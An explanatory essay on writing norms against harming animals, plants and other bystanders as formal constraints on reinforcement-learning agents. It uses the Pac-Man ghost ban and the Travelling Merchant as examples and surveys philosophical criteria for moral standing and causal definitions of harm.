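# Writing norms against harm to animals, plants and other bystanders as formal constraints on autonomous agents

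## Agents, norms and the Pac-Man example

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal that people have set for it. Its environment usually also contains animals, plants, other machines and people who happen to be nearby. The term "non-player entities", borrowed from games, can cover all of these and anything else in the environment that the agent's actions can affect, except the agent itself and the people it works for. A norm against harming them limits how the agent may reach its goal. Researchers who try to write such norms as formal constraints draw on reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error with numerical rewards, and deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions.

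"Do not harm the animals" is clear to a person, who already has a fair idea of what an animal is, what would hurt it and how much trouble is worth taking to avoid that. The agents in this literature start without that knowledge and have only positions, moves and points. For the norm to affect such an agent, somebody has to pick out an event that the program can detect, and then either block the moves that lead to it or deduct points for them.

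### States, rewards and labels

A robot mower is cutting a lawn of three strips. When it is due to mow the second strip, a hedgehog is crossing that strip and will have left it one time step later. The usual model for such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (where the mower and the hedgehog are, and which strips still need cutting), a set of actions (mow the next strip, or wait), the probability of reaching each possible next state after each action, and a reward, which is a number attached to each step. In this example, the mower earns 10 for every strip it cuts. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the mower got there.

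A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Policies are compared by their expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a mower that cuts the three strips without a pause collects 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. A mower that waits one step for the hedgehog collects 10 + 0 + 8.1 + 7.29 = 25.39. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected sum, so the optimal mower drives over the hedgehog, which is part of the state but not of the reward.

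A norm about the hedgehog needs a vocabulary, and a labelling function supplies it. In its simplest form it maps each state to the basic statements that are true there, such as "hedgehog ahead". Many norms concern what the agent does, however, whatever state results. For that reason Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, attach the labels to pairs of a state and an action, so that a formula can mention the mowing as well as the hedgehog. (They belong to a group of logicians at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna, which has produced much of the work on this subject.)

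A game program already tracks where everything is, so it can supply the labels, but on a real lawn somebody has to build a hedgehog detector. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, concede that a ready-made labelling function would be a strong assumption in many real problems, and suggest that a separate technique such as object detection in images could provide it. That is reasonable, but the norm then protects only what the detector labels as a hedgehog.

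### Kinds of norm

Regulative norms govern behaviour. Logicians write O(p | q) for the obligation to make p true when q is true. A prohibition is an obligation to make p false when q is true, so F(p | q) = O(¬p | q), where ¬ means "not". The norm that the mower must not mow when a hedgehog is ahead becomes F(mow | hedgehog ahead).

An action is weakly permitted if no norm prohibits it. A strong permission is an explicit exception to a prohibition. If a general rule protects every animal on the lawn, for example, the owner might add that the mower may carry on when the animal is a slug. A contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect when the agent has violated another norm. If the mower has hit a hedgehog, it must stop and alert its owner. An ordinary safety constraint cannot include such a clause because it describes only runs in which nothing went wrong. As Neufeld and colleagues put it, norms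 define ideal rather than actual behaviour, and an agent can break them.

Constitutive norms, by contrast, have the form "X counts as Y in context C". *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni) connects them with John Searle's distinction between brute facts and institutional facts, in which "counts as" rules create institutional facts from brute ones. Prohibitions usually concern something abstract, like harm, so an agent needs such rules to determine which of its concrete moves are prohibited. For example, driving forward counts as harming an animal in the context where a hedgehog sits on the next strip.

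### The rules of Pac-Man

Experiments on norms for learning agents mostly take place in small artificial worlds. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed the papers that had appeared before January 2024 and found that they had very few test settings in common, which makes methods hard to compare. One exception is the arcade game Pac-Man with a ban on eating the ghosts, which several teams have used.

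Pac-Man, the agent, moves through a maze full of food pellets. At each step it goes north, south, east or west, or stops. It gains 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point at every step. Two ghosts roam the corridors. If Pac-Man collides with one, it loses 500 points and the game ends. When Pac-Man eats one of the maze's two power pellets, the ghosts enter a "scared" state for 40 frames. In this state they move at half speed, and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. An eaten ghost returns to the box in the centre of the maze and resumes its normal state.

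With two power pellets and two ghosts, Pac-Man can eat at most four ghosts in a game, for 800 points. The maze in most of the experiments has 97 pellets and a maximum score of 2,170. A perfect player who obeys the norm against eating ghosts can score only 1,370, which is more than a third less. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler use a smaller maze with 55 pellets and a maximum of 1,795, where the same 800 points are a larger share of the total. The game is a useful test because the norm conflicts with scoring. If obeying the norm didn't lower the score, an agent could comply by accident, and nobody could tell whether the norm had affected its behavior.

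### Learning the norm from demonstrations

The ban on eating ghosts comes from *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), by Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research. They published a shorter account as *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019). They were interested in constraints that a society follows but has not spelled out. The agent is not given the rule about ghosts and has to infer it from examples of play in which nobody eats them.

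The design has three parts. An ordinary reinforcement learner trains on the game's points and produces a reward-maximising policy, which averaged 1,676 points over 100 games. A second learner applies inverse reinforcement learning to 100 demonstrations, inferring a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. Training on that inferred reward produces a constrained policy, which averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game.

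The third part, the orchestrator, decides at every step which of the two policies gets to move. It is a contextual bandit (as in "one-armed bandit"), an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of a few options in the light of the current situation and learns from how well its pick turned out. The feedback it receives is

λ(r_C + γV_C) + (1 − λ)(r_R + γV_R).

Here r_R is the number of game points earned in the step, and r_C is the reward that the inferred function assigns to the same step. V_R and V_C are the values of the next state under the reward-maximising and constrained policies, so the orchestrator takes later consequences into account. The user sets λ between 0, where only points count, and 1, where only the constraint counts.

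Noothigattu and colleagues keep two policies, although the constrained one already avoids ghosts, because people who are good at showing what not to do may be poor at scoring points, and because demonstrations may be missing for some parts of the environment. They could have combined the two goals earlier, by adding the reward functions or pooling the demonstrations, but they combined them at the level of policies so that an observer can see which policy the agent is following at any moment. For moderate values of λ, the result is easy to understand. The agent plays greedily while no ghost is scared, since it cannot break the norm then, and switches to the constrained policy as soon as one is.

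The agent ate many ghosts at values of λ up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22. The parameter was meant to allow gradual trade-offs, but in practice it switched the norm on or off. This is probably because every ghost brings the same 200 points and an inferred penalty of roughly 930 points, after rescaling to match the size of the game's own rewards, so a setting that makes one ghost worth eating makes nearly all of them worth eating. The reward and penalty balance at a λ of about 0.18, not far from where the jump occurred.

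The agent learned less of the norm than the description suggests. Noothigattu and colleagues did not collect demonstrations from humans. They generated them with an agent trained with a penalty of 1,000 points per ghost eaten, and added 3% random moves to imitate human error. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real domain, where the exact constraint is unknown. They also gave the inverse learner four features from which to build its reward function, including "number of ghosts eaten in this step", so it had to find only the weight of that event.

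The inferred reward function also exaggerates the penalty for eating a ghost, making it about four times as bad as losing the game, when for the demonstrating agent it was at most twice as bad. Either weighting produces an agent that leaves ghosts alone, so observers cannot tell from the behaviour how heavily the demonstrator penalised eating one.

### Writing the norm down

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, used the same maze and the same ban, which they named the "vegan" norm, but gave it to the agent as an explicit rule. They credit the earlier system with smoothly combining compliance and good play, but object that its ethical reasoning stays partly implicit. An observer can see that the constrained policy is being applied, but the system does not justify particular moves, and it is unclear how transparent it would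 remain with a dozen norms instead of one. Exceptions, conflicts between norms and contrary-to-duty obligations are hard to capture in a learned policy. When a norm is part of the learning process, changing it requires retraining from scratch.

Neufeld and colleagues instead put a theorem prover between the game and the agent. At each step, the prover determines which moves comply with the written norms, and the learned policy chooses among them. "Counts as" rules link the ban on eating ghosts to the game's controls. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost when the ghost is scared and within reach in that direction. The norm can be changed by editing the rules, without changing the policy. They did this for a "vegetarian" Pac-Man, which is forbidden to eat only the blue ghost.

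In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, the Vienna group's Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) add that it is hard to gather enough human demonstrations and to make sure that they show ethical or legal conduct. Skipping the logic and attaching a punishment to each bad event by hand is not enough either. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni argue that in a large environment the list of events becomes tedious or impossible to complete, and that a list of numbers does not show anyone the rule behind it.

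However, somebody must be able to state a norm before it can be written down, and people follow many norms that nobody has ever put into words. Norms also get harder to code by hand as agents move from mazes to streets. Neither problem arises for a ban on eating ghosts, so Pac-Man somewhat favours the written approach. It is much less clear how well that approach would work for a norm like "be considerate to wildlife".

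### The Travelling Merchant

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni also built a second test world, the Travelling Merchant. The agent is a merchant who crosses a map from home to a market, gathering wood from trees and ore from rocks along the way. It earns points for extracting goods and for unloading them at the market, and loses points for unloading them anywhere else. In some cells, bandits attack, and the merchant can fight, negotiate or try to escape. Fighting ends the attack, negotiating ends it but means giving up the whole inventory, and escape always fails in the published experiments. The labels record, among other things, whether the merchant is at a tree, whether it is under attack, what it is carrying and whether the sun has set. Guided only by its reward, the agent takes the route with the most resources and fights its way through.

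As in Pac-Man, restraint lowers the agent's score. Neufeld and colleagues work through a small map with one dangerous cell, one rock and one tree, where an extraction earns 50 points, an item sold at the market earns 100, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Starting from the dangerous cell, a merchant that takes both ore and wood can expect 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰, or about 143 points. One that leaves the tree alone can expect 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰, or about 75 points, a reduction of nearly half.

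Norms in the merchant's world can have features that the vegan rule lacks. An "environmentally friendly" set of norms forbids extracting wood but permits it when the merchant has none. A "pacifist" set forbids the merchant from entering dangerous areas and adds a contrary-to-duty obligation to hand over its goods if it has entered one and is attacked. Another norm requires the merchant to reach the market before sundown, which on some maps is possible only by crossing a dangerous cell.

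The ghosts, trees and bandits in these games are stand-ins, and nobody in this literature claims that a Pac-Man ghost suffers. "Scared" is the name of a setting that lasts 40 frames, and Noothigattu and colleagues write that they chose the ban on eating ghosts "for the sake of demonstration". Researchers also stipulate which ghosts the norm protects. The vegetarian Pac-Man of 2022 had to spare the blue ghost, while the later version by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler is permitted to eat it. In an application, a moral patient, meaning a being that can be wronged or harmed in its own right, would take the ghost's place, and someone would have to decide which beings count as moral patients.

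## Which entities a norm against harm can protect

The mower's norm so far covers only hedgehogs. A more general version would be F(harm(x) | protected(x)), which prohibits harming any entity x in a protected class. "Protected" then needs "counts as" rules of its own. A hedgehog counts as protected and a frog probably does too, but whoever writes the rules must also decide whether grass does.

Moral patients have moral standing, which means that they matter morally for their own sake (Sebo 2022, *Moral Circle Explosion*). The main candidates for what gives a being this standing are sentience, having interests, being the subject of a life, and having a good of one's own.

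### Harm to a being and damage to a thing

Sebo contrasts a person with a painting. People may have a duty not to destroy either, but only the person matters for their own sake. *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (Feinberg, 1974) draws the same line between duties *regarding* a thing and duties *to* it. The custodians of the Taj Mahal keep it in repair for the sake of the nation and of art lovers. They cannot help or hurt the building itself, because it has no wishes, drives or aims.

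The two sorts of duty need different formulas. A rule about property has to include a second party, as in F(damage(x) | y owns x ∧ ¬(y consents)), where ∧ means "and". The owner of a garden gnome can lift this prohibition by telling the mower to carry on, but the owner of the lawn cannot waive the protection of a hedgehog with moral standing. A designer who protects hedgehogs only because the neighbours like watching them has in effect written the same kind of rule as for the gnome, and the hedgehogs lose their protection when the neighbours move away.

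Some things come under both rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* gives the example of a wild plant that is useful as a medicinal ingredient and may also have value in itself. Only the second kind of value creates a direct duty to protect the plant. A farmer's cow is likewise both property and, on most accounts, a being that people can wrong.

Lawyers have sometimes read laws against cruelty to animals as gnome rules. Feinberg quotes Louis Schwartz, who held that the laws exist to spare the feelings of people who identify with a tortured dog. Feinberg finds this contrived. He argues that people would hardly have such feelings unless they believed that animals deserve protection for their own sake. The feelings are good evidence that people believe this, but they don't settle whether the belief is right.

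### Feeling, wanting and having a life

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer defends sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, as the criterion. Callicott's 1980 article *Animal Liberation* summarises the reasoning before attacking the view. Pain is bad, and moral agents ought to reduce what is bad. Pain is equally bad whoever suffers it, so nobody may give their own more weight. Animals suffer, so their suffering counts as human suffering does. Rival criteria such as reason or speech would exclude human infants, whom hardly anyone is willing to use in painful experiments.

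If this argument works, it shows that sentience is sufficient for moral standing. To exclude plants, Singer also has to show that it is necessary. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Sagoff, he holds that only a being with subjective experiences can have "interests in the full sense". Moore, writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, objects that plants have interests too, because things can be good for them whether or not they take an interest in anything. He argues that if favouring one's own species is arbitrary, so is favouring beings that feel. Singer holds that plants would matter if they could feel pain, but this repeats his criterion without defending it.

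Feinberg defends what he calls the interest principle, that only beings that have, or can have, interests can have rights. He gives two reasons. A holder of rights must be capable of being represented, and a representative represents interests. It must also be able to benefit in its own person, and a being without interests has no "sake" for anyone to act for. He takes interests to consist of desires and aims, and holds that a creature that desires something must have at least a rudimentary belief about it. A thirsty cow has such a belief when it walks to the trough expecting water. An oak has no beliefs, so it has no desires or interests.

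But people also say that plants have needs, and that they flourish or wither. Feinberg replies that "need" has two senses. A car needs oil to run, but running out is not bad for the car, whereas a child who needs a meal is worse off without it. He says trees need water only in the way cars need oil. As for flourishing, gardeners pinch off dead flowers before seeds form so that the bush will produce more flowers. People say the bush is flourishing, although the gardener has frustrated the bush's own tendency to make seeds.

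Weeds are harder for Feinberg to explain, since they flourish when nobody wants them to. He concedes in a footnote that people speak of weeds flourishing, and attributes this to irony or an animistic metaphor. He dismisses the point rather quickly, and the case for plants begins with such tendencies to flourish.

The interest principle differs slightly from Singer's criterion, since a creature that felt pain but had no beliefs would pass Singer's test and might fail Feinberg's. It also leads to a weaker norm. Feinberg finds it implausible to give individual animals a right to life like that of humans, and he accepts killing them humanely for a legitimate purpose. His rule would prohibit cruelty to a cow but permit its slaughter under those conditions.

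Regan (2004), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, argues for a much stricter rule and bases it on a richer mental life. A "subject-of-a-life" perceives, believes, desires, remembers and plans, and what happens to it matters to it. Every such subject, he argues, has inherent value, which it has as an individual, however well or badly its life is going. Inherent value does not come in degrees, so all subjects have it equally, and it gives them a right to respectful treatment. Nobody may treat them as resources, or justify an intentional harm to one of them by adding up the benefits to others.

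Regan says that nobody knows exactly which beings are subjects-of-a-life. He draws a deliberately cautious line at mentally normal mammals aged one year or more, and in later work he argued that birds are subjects too and that fish may be. He treats being a subject as sufficient for inherent value but doesn't claim that it is necessary. The criterion is therefore awkward to turn into a formula, because it identifies beings to protect without establishing which entities the agent may harm.

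Warren's *Difficulties with the Strong Animal Rights Position* (1987) criticized both Regan's concept of inherent value and the line he draws between animals that have it and those that don't. She argued that Regan describes inherent value almost entirely by what it is not, and never explains why having certain experiences should confer it. She also objected that because inherent value is all or nothing, his view requires a sharp boundary between animals with the same right to life as a human being and animals with none, although self-awareness and foresight seem to come in degrees. Regan advises giving unclear cases the benefit of the doubt. Warren replied that most animals are unclear cases, and that in many climates people can hardly live without killing mosquitoes and cockroaches.

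Regan defends inherent value by arguing that the best overall theory needs it. He argues that grading individuals by their worth has served to justify slavery, and that a theory which only adds up welfare would excuse abusing one individual if others gained enough. These are reasons to want the concept, but they don't show which beings it applies to. Warren preferred to give rights to all sentient animals and let the strength of those rights vary. A programmer would still need a sharp line between protected and unprotected beings, because a label is either true or false, and would have to represent any difference in strength through the penalties.

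### Having a good of one's own

Biocentrists give moral standing to every living thing. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, reduces the first part of their case to the inference that all living organisms have a good of their own because they are goal-directed, functionally organised systems. Kenneth Goodpaster, in "On Being Morally Considerable" (1978), pointed to plants' "obvious tendencies to maintain and heal themselves". Paul Taylor, in *Respect for Nature* (1986), described an organism as a "teleological (goal-directed) centre of life". The function of an oak's roots is to take up water and nutrients, so drought is bad for the oak, even if no person cares and the oak feels nothing.

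Moosavi points out that a good of one's own is at best a necessary condition for moral standing. Someone can agree that acid is bad for a fungus and still ask why anybody should care. Taylor goes on to claim that whatever has a good of its own has inherent worth and therefore deserves respect. He supports this with an outlook more than a proof. In *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, Taylor (1981) describes an attitude of respect, beliefs about the natural world that make the attitude appropriate, and rules for acting on it. Readers who don't share those beliefs have little reason to accept his claim.

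Most critics attack the earlier step, from functions to a good. A chef's knife is functionally organised too, with a curved blade for rocking and a sharp edge for fine cuts, yet few people think the dishwasher harms it in a way that matters morally. Biocentrists usually reply that a machine's purposes come from people, while an organism's are its own. The course notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)* apply this to guided missiles, which have a target but no welfare, and to a car, whose "need" for oil is its owner's. Feinberg had used much the same car example to argue that trees have no interests.

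John Basl thinks that the reply fails. Synthetic biologists engineer living organisms, and every sense he can find in which a machine's purposes are derivative also applies to some organisms. On his account, an organism has an end if selection for that end occurred among its ancestors, at the level of individual organisms, and whatever promotes the end is good for the organism. Basl and Sandler, in *The good of non-sentient entities*, accept that ordinary artifacts will then also have a good of their own.

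Others take that result as a refutation. *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, a review of Basl's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sets out a dilemma for biocentrists. If they reject the account based on selection, they lose what Basl considers the only available ground for saying a tree has a welfare. If they accept it, they must give moral status to many things that, in Basl's view, nobody wants to include. Moosavi thinks a non-reductionist account of functions can exclude machines, but concedes that this version of the argument has a more limited reach.

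If cutting grass harms it, a norm that protects every living thing prohibits a robot mower's entire job. Taylor knew that people have to harm other organisms to live. According to the notes *Duties and Priority Principles of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism*, one of his principles allows self-defence against organisms that threaten life or basic health. Long grass poses no such threat, so the designer would have to add a strong permission for mowing it, and then decide whether that permission extends to other plants in the lawn, such as daisies.

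### Individuals, herds and habitats

The criteria so far all apply to individuals. Feinberg writes that individual elephants can have interests but their species cannot, because a species has no beliefs or wants. He still thinks that preserving a species may matter more than preserving one animal, but that people owe this to future human beings and not to the species. According to the notes on *Respect for Nature*, Taylor holds a similar view, that the good of a species is just the total or average good of its members.

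Callicott defends the "land ethic" of the conservationist Aldo Leopold, who judged actions by whether they help to keep the "biotic community" whole, stable and beautiful. Callicott compares this community to a body. Exercise stresses some parts of the body and uses up cells faster, which people accept for the sake of their health. Ecologists likewise describe plants, animals, soils and waters as a system of connected parts, and for Callicott the good of that system determines how much each part is worth. On this view, honey bees have a greater moral claim than rabbits, which are more sensitive but plentiful and less important to the system, and the value of an individual deer falls as the number of deer rises.

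Hunting deer can therefore be a duty when their numbers threaten a habitat. Suppose that an autonomous system manages a wood with 200 deer, and that the young trees can survive the browsing of only 120. Its designer could choose among these norms:

- **Individual:** F(kill(d)), for every deer d.
- **Population:** F(kill(d) | herd ≤ 60), which protects the herd from dying out.
- **Habitat:** O(cull | herd > 120).

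With 200 deer in the wood, the individual norm forbids the cull, the population norm allows it and the habitat norm requires it, so no policy can satisfy both the individual and habitat norms. The designer might avoid this conflict by wording the habitat norm as an obligation to reduce browsing instead of to cull, since a fence around the young trees could then satisfy both. The norms also need different labels. The individual norm requires a detector that registers each killing, while the other two require a reliable count of the herd.

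Callicott anticipates the objection that a system which ranks individuals by their use to an impersonal good is hardly an ethic. He replies that Plato ranked people by their use to the city, and nobody denies that Plato had an ethics. This is not very reassuring, since Callicott himself lists infanticide among Plato's recommendations. He also applies the reasoning to people, suggesting that as omnivores they should perhaps be about twice as numerous as bears, allowing for size. Anyone who wants to apply the habitat norm to deer but not to people needs a reason to treat them differently, and that reason will have to concern individual people or individual deer.

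### A cow, an oak, an ant colony and a household robot

If a farmer owns all four of these and orders an autonomous tractor to flatten them, the property rule does not apply, because the owner has consented. Each then has only the protection it has in its own right.

| Meaning of "protected" | Cow | Oak | Ant colony | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient | Yes | No | Each ant, if ants can feel | Only if it has experiences |
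| Has interests | Yes, against cruelty | No | Each ant, if ants have desires | No |
| Subject of a life | Yes, from the age of one | Not established | Unclear | Not established |
| Has a good of its own | Yes | Yes | Each ant | Disputed |
| Valuable to the biotic community | Rarely | Depends on its role | Depends on its role | No |

The cow is well protected except under the land ethic. Callicott calls farm animals "living artifacts" and thinks that a herd of cattle can blight a landscape as badly as a fleet of off-road vehicles. Under Regan's criterion, the tractor would also have to estimate ages, because a ten-month-old calf is younger than his cutoff, though he doesn't deny that it may be a subject.

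Whether the norm can protect the ants depends on facts about their minds. Warren thought that insects and spiders were probably sentient, because injured ones sometimes act as if in pain and because a capacity for pain would help a mobile animal survive. She admitted that nobody knew whether spiders feel anything like pain. The choice between the ant and the colony as the unit also matters. If each ant has a good of its own, crushing a nest of 10,000 may be 10,000 violations. On Basl's definition, the colony itself has ends only if it counts as an individual organism.

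*Consider the Xenobot* reports that environmental ethicists generally deny that artifacts have interests of their own. On that view, the robot would have no protection once its owner has consented. The sentience criterion would give the same result for any robot without experiences. However, Mogensen notes in *Once More Without Feeling* that a growing number of philosophers doubt that moral standing requires consciousness. If they are right, a robot's lack of feeling would not be enough to exclude it.

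No camera detects sentience or inherent value, so in practice the designer replaces the criterion with a list of types. With ∨ for "or", the tractor's norm could be any of these:

- **Sentience, assuming that ants feel nothing:** F(harm(x) | cow(x))
- **Subject of a life, using Regan's line:** F(harm(x) | cow(x) ∧ age(x) ≥ 1)
- **Good of its own, without machines:** F(harm(x) | cow(x) ∨ oak(x) ∨ ant(x))

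The land ethic has no fixed list of protected types, so it doesn't fit this pattern. Its condition would have to describe the state of the habitat, as in the norm for culling deer.

### A list of victims from 2026

Designers can also use an existing list of possible victims. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) sorts more than 66 types of harm into eleven categories and classifies victims separately. One class of victims is non-human life, which is divided into animals, plants and crops, and "other lifeforms", including artificial and extraterrestrial ones. The list also includes ecosystems, roads, software, languages and religious beliefs.

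Khan and Prithula's list is useful as a checklist, since it makes designers less likely to overlook entities such as crops, but it is much less useful for deciding what deserves protection. They define harm as any adverse effect on individuals, groups, systems or environments, which does not distinguish hurting a cow from denting a car. Their entry for animals covers "sentient or domesticated" ones, although domestication usually makes an animal somebody's property and is not an obvious ground for moral standing.

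Khan and Prithula support the list of victims with about one sentence for each of eleven ethical theories. Under environmental ethics, they count harm to forests as wrong even if it affects no person directly, but no entry deals with individual plants. They include animals under natural law theory, arguing that some harms disrupt the natural order. Under utilitarianism, they name groups of people and ecosystems but not animals, although the best-known utilitarian argument in this area is about animals. They cite none of the philosophers who worked out the criteria for moral standing.

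They also report a "strong consensus" among the theories that environmental harm, which includes harm to animals and plants, is wrong. They assigned the scores themselves, giving 3 if a theory condemns a harm directly, 2 if indirectly and 1 if conditionally. Their figures match a statistical test of whether the average score differs from zero. No theory received a zero for any category, so such a test was bound to find a significant result. A single score for the whole category cannot show whether a theory that condemns harming cows also condemns felling oaks.

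This classification counts the cow, the oak, the ants, the robot and the road under the tractor as victims. If the designer replaced "protected" with "victim", the tractor would have to treat causing a pothole and killing a cow as violations of the same norm.

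## When an action counts as harming

If a tractor must not harm cows, its designer has to know which of its actions harm them. Running over a cow clearly harms it. Driving past an empty trough without filling it is harder to classify, because the tractor does nothing to the cow, yet the cow goes thirsty.

The most widely accepted definition of harm compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. On this "counterfactual comparative account", as Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event harms a subject overall if and only if the subject is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. The closest world is, roughly, the one that differs least from ours apart from the missing event.

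An event can harm an animal in some respect (a pro tanto harm) without harming it overall. A vaccination hurts a cow for a moment but leaves it better off on balance, so it is at most a pro tanto harm. The comparative account in *What it means for an event to harm* covers pro tanto harms. A norm for a farm robot should probably use the overall sense, because otherwise the robot could never vaccinate an animal.

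The account does not require a list of bad states such as pain or disease. It applies to any being that can be better or worse off, so whether anyone can harm an oak depends on whether the oak has a good of its own.

### A deer, some tomatoes and a set of golf clubs

Anna shoots a deer that Bert would have shot a moment later if she had not. On the comparative account she did not harm the deer, because it would have died anyway. Bert did not harm it either, because he never fired. This is a case of pre-emption, in which one event brings about a result that another event was about to bring about. The same problem could easily arise with two logging robots working the same wood. On this account, neither would harm a tree by felling it, as long as the other was ready to fell it.

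One example of an omission is a man who promises to water his neighbour's tomatoes but forgets, so they die. If plants can be harmed at all, he seems to have harmed them. The comparative account agrees, since they would have lived if he had watered them. But it also implies that the postman who passed the garden every day harmed them, since they would have lived if the postman had watered them.

*Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) describes the standard example of a failure to benefit, in which Batman does not give Robin a new set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than he would have been with them, but Batman has not harmed him. In much the same way, a walker who eats his own sandwich in front of a hungry fox fails to benefit the fox but does not harm it.

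Some philosophers have drawn drastic conclusions from such cases. Ben Bradley called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with notions that cause fewer problems. Hanna defends the comparative account. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, attributes the problem to judging every act by the same criterion, and would give a special role to the alternatives that bear on the question a situation raises. That may well be how people think about the postman, but a programmer would still have to work out the relevant alternatives for each situation in advance.

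### Causes, contrasts and a default

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argue that pre-emption is an old problem about causation, and that the solution found there also works for harm. Their causal model describes a situation with variables. Factors outside the model set the values of the *exogenous* variables. Each *endogenous* variable has an equation that calculates its value from the others. A *context* is a choice of values for the exogenous variables, and it determines the values of the endogenous ones. To find what would have happened if a variable X had taken the value x′, one replaces the equation for X with X = x′ and recalculates.

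For the deer, let A = 1 if Anna shoots, B = 1 if Bert shoots and D = 1 if the deer dies. Bert shoots only if Anna doesn't, and either shot is fatal:

B = ¬A  
D = A ∨ B

In the actual context Anna shoots, so A = 1, B = 0 and D = 1.

Next comes a definition of causation that always names a contrast. The event X = x *rather than* X = x′ causes φ *rather than* φ′ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happen.
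- **AC2.** There is a set W of variables, possibly empty, such that φ′ would have happened if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values. φ and φ′ cannot both be true.
- **AC3.** X is minimal. If it consists of several variables, no smaller group of them would be enough.

When W is empty, AC2 is the "but for" test: but for X = x, φ would not have happened. The comparative account uses only this test. Holding some variables at their actual values solves the problem of pre-emption.

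To get from causation to harm, Beckers and colleagues add an outcome variable O, a utility function u that gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and a default utility d, also between 0 and 1. X = x harms a being if there are an outcome o and an alternative x′ such that:

- **H1.** u(o) < d. The outcome is worse for the being than the default.
- **H2.** For some outcome o′, X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than O = o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

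The harm is *strict* if one more condition holds:

- **H3.** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would have followed from x′ with no other variable held fixed.

Beckers and colleagues write about harm to people, but their formulas require only a utility function. Suppose a living deer has utility 1, a dead one has utility 0, and the default is 1. H1 holds, since 0 < 1. For H2, take A = 0 as the alternative. AC1 holds because Anna shot and the deer died. For AC2, let W contain only B, held at its actual value, 0. If neither Anna nor Bert shoots, then D = 0 ∨ 0 = 0 and the deer lives. AC3 holds trivially, because A is a single variable. Living is better for the deer than dying, so H2 holds and Anna harmed it.

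The harm is also strict. If Anna had not shot, and nothing else were held fixed, Bert would have shot and the deer would still have died, so the required inequality holds as 0 ≤ 0. The comparative account uses only this last comparison, and because the two outcomes are equal, it implies that Anna did no harm.

The default determines whether a failure to benefit someone counts as harm. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so the default is the utility of not having them, H1 fails, and Batman did no harm. The same model can give the opposite answer in a different setting. A waiter who receives no tip has been harmed in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in a European country where he can't. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage and give no general method for choosing the default.

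H3 matters when an action prevents something worse. In the main example, an autonomous car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, but Bob, its driver, would need ten to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. His utility is 0.5, compared with 0 for the collision and 1 for no injury. With a default utility of 1, H1 and H2 hold, because Bob would have been unhurt if the car had still missed the vehicle, as it actually did, but had not hit the fence. H3 fails, because doing nothing would have led to the collision. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

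Bob thinks he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes "alert Bob" as an option, the harm becomes strict. The definition doesn't settle which options belong in the model, but it does show what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about.

### Harm measured against a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep the comparative account and turn it into a quantity. In place of a default utility they use a default action, ā. If an agent takes action a in context x and the outcome is y, the harm is

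h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

summed over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. (For continuous outcomes the sum becomes an integral.) P is the probability that the default would have led to y*, given what actually happened, and U is the utility. The maximum ensures that only losses count. A matching formula for benefit counts only gains.

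The main example in "Counterfactual Harm" is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to 80% survival, so an agent that looks only at survival has no reason to prefer either. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it, so its expected harm compared with no treatment is 0.1. The expected harm of treatment 1 is zero.

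Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Here that is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore accepts any additional harm that comes with an equal additional benefit. Richens and colleagues suggest maximising U − λh instead, where λ > 0 makes the agent averse to harm. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they found a dose that reduced expected harm by 90% compared with the most effective dose, while reducing the improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

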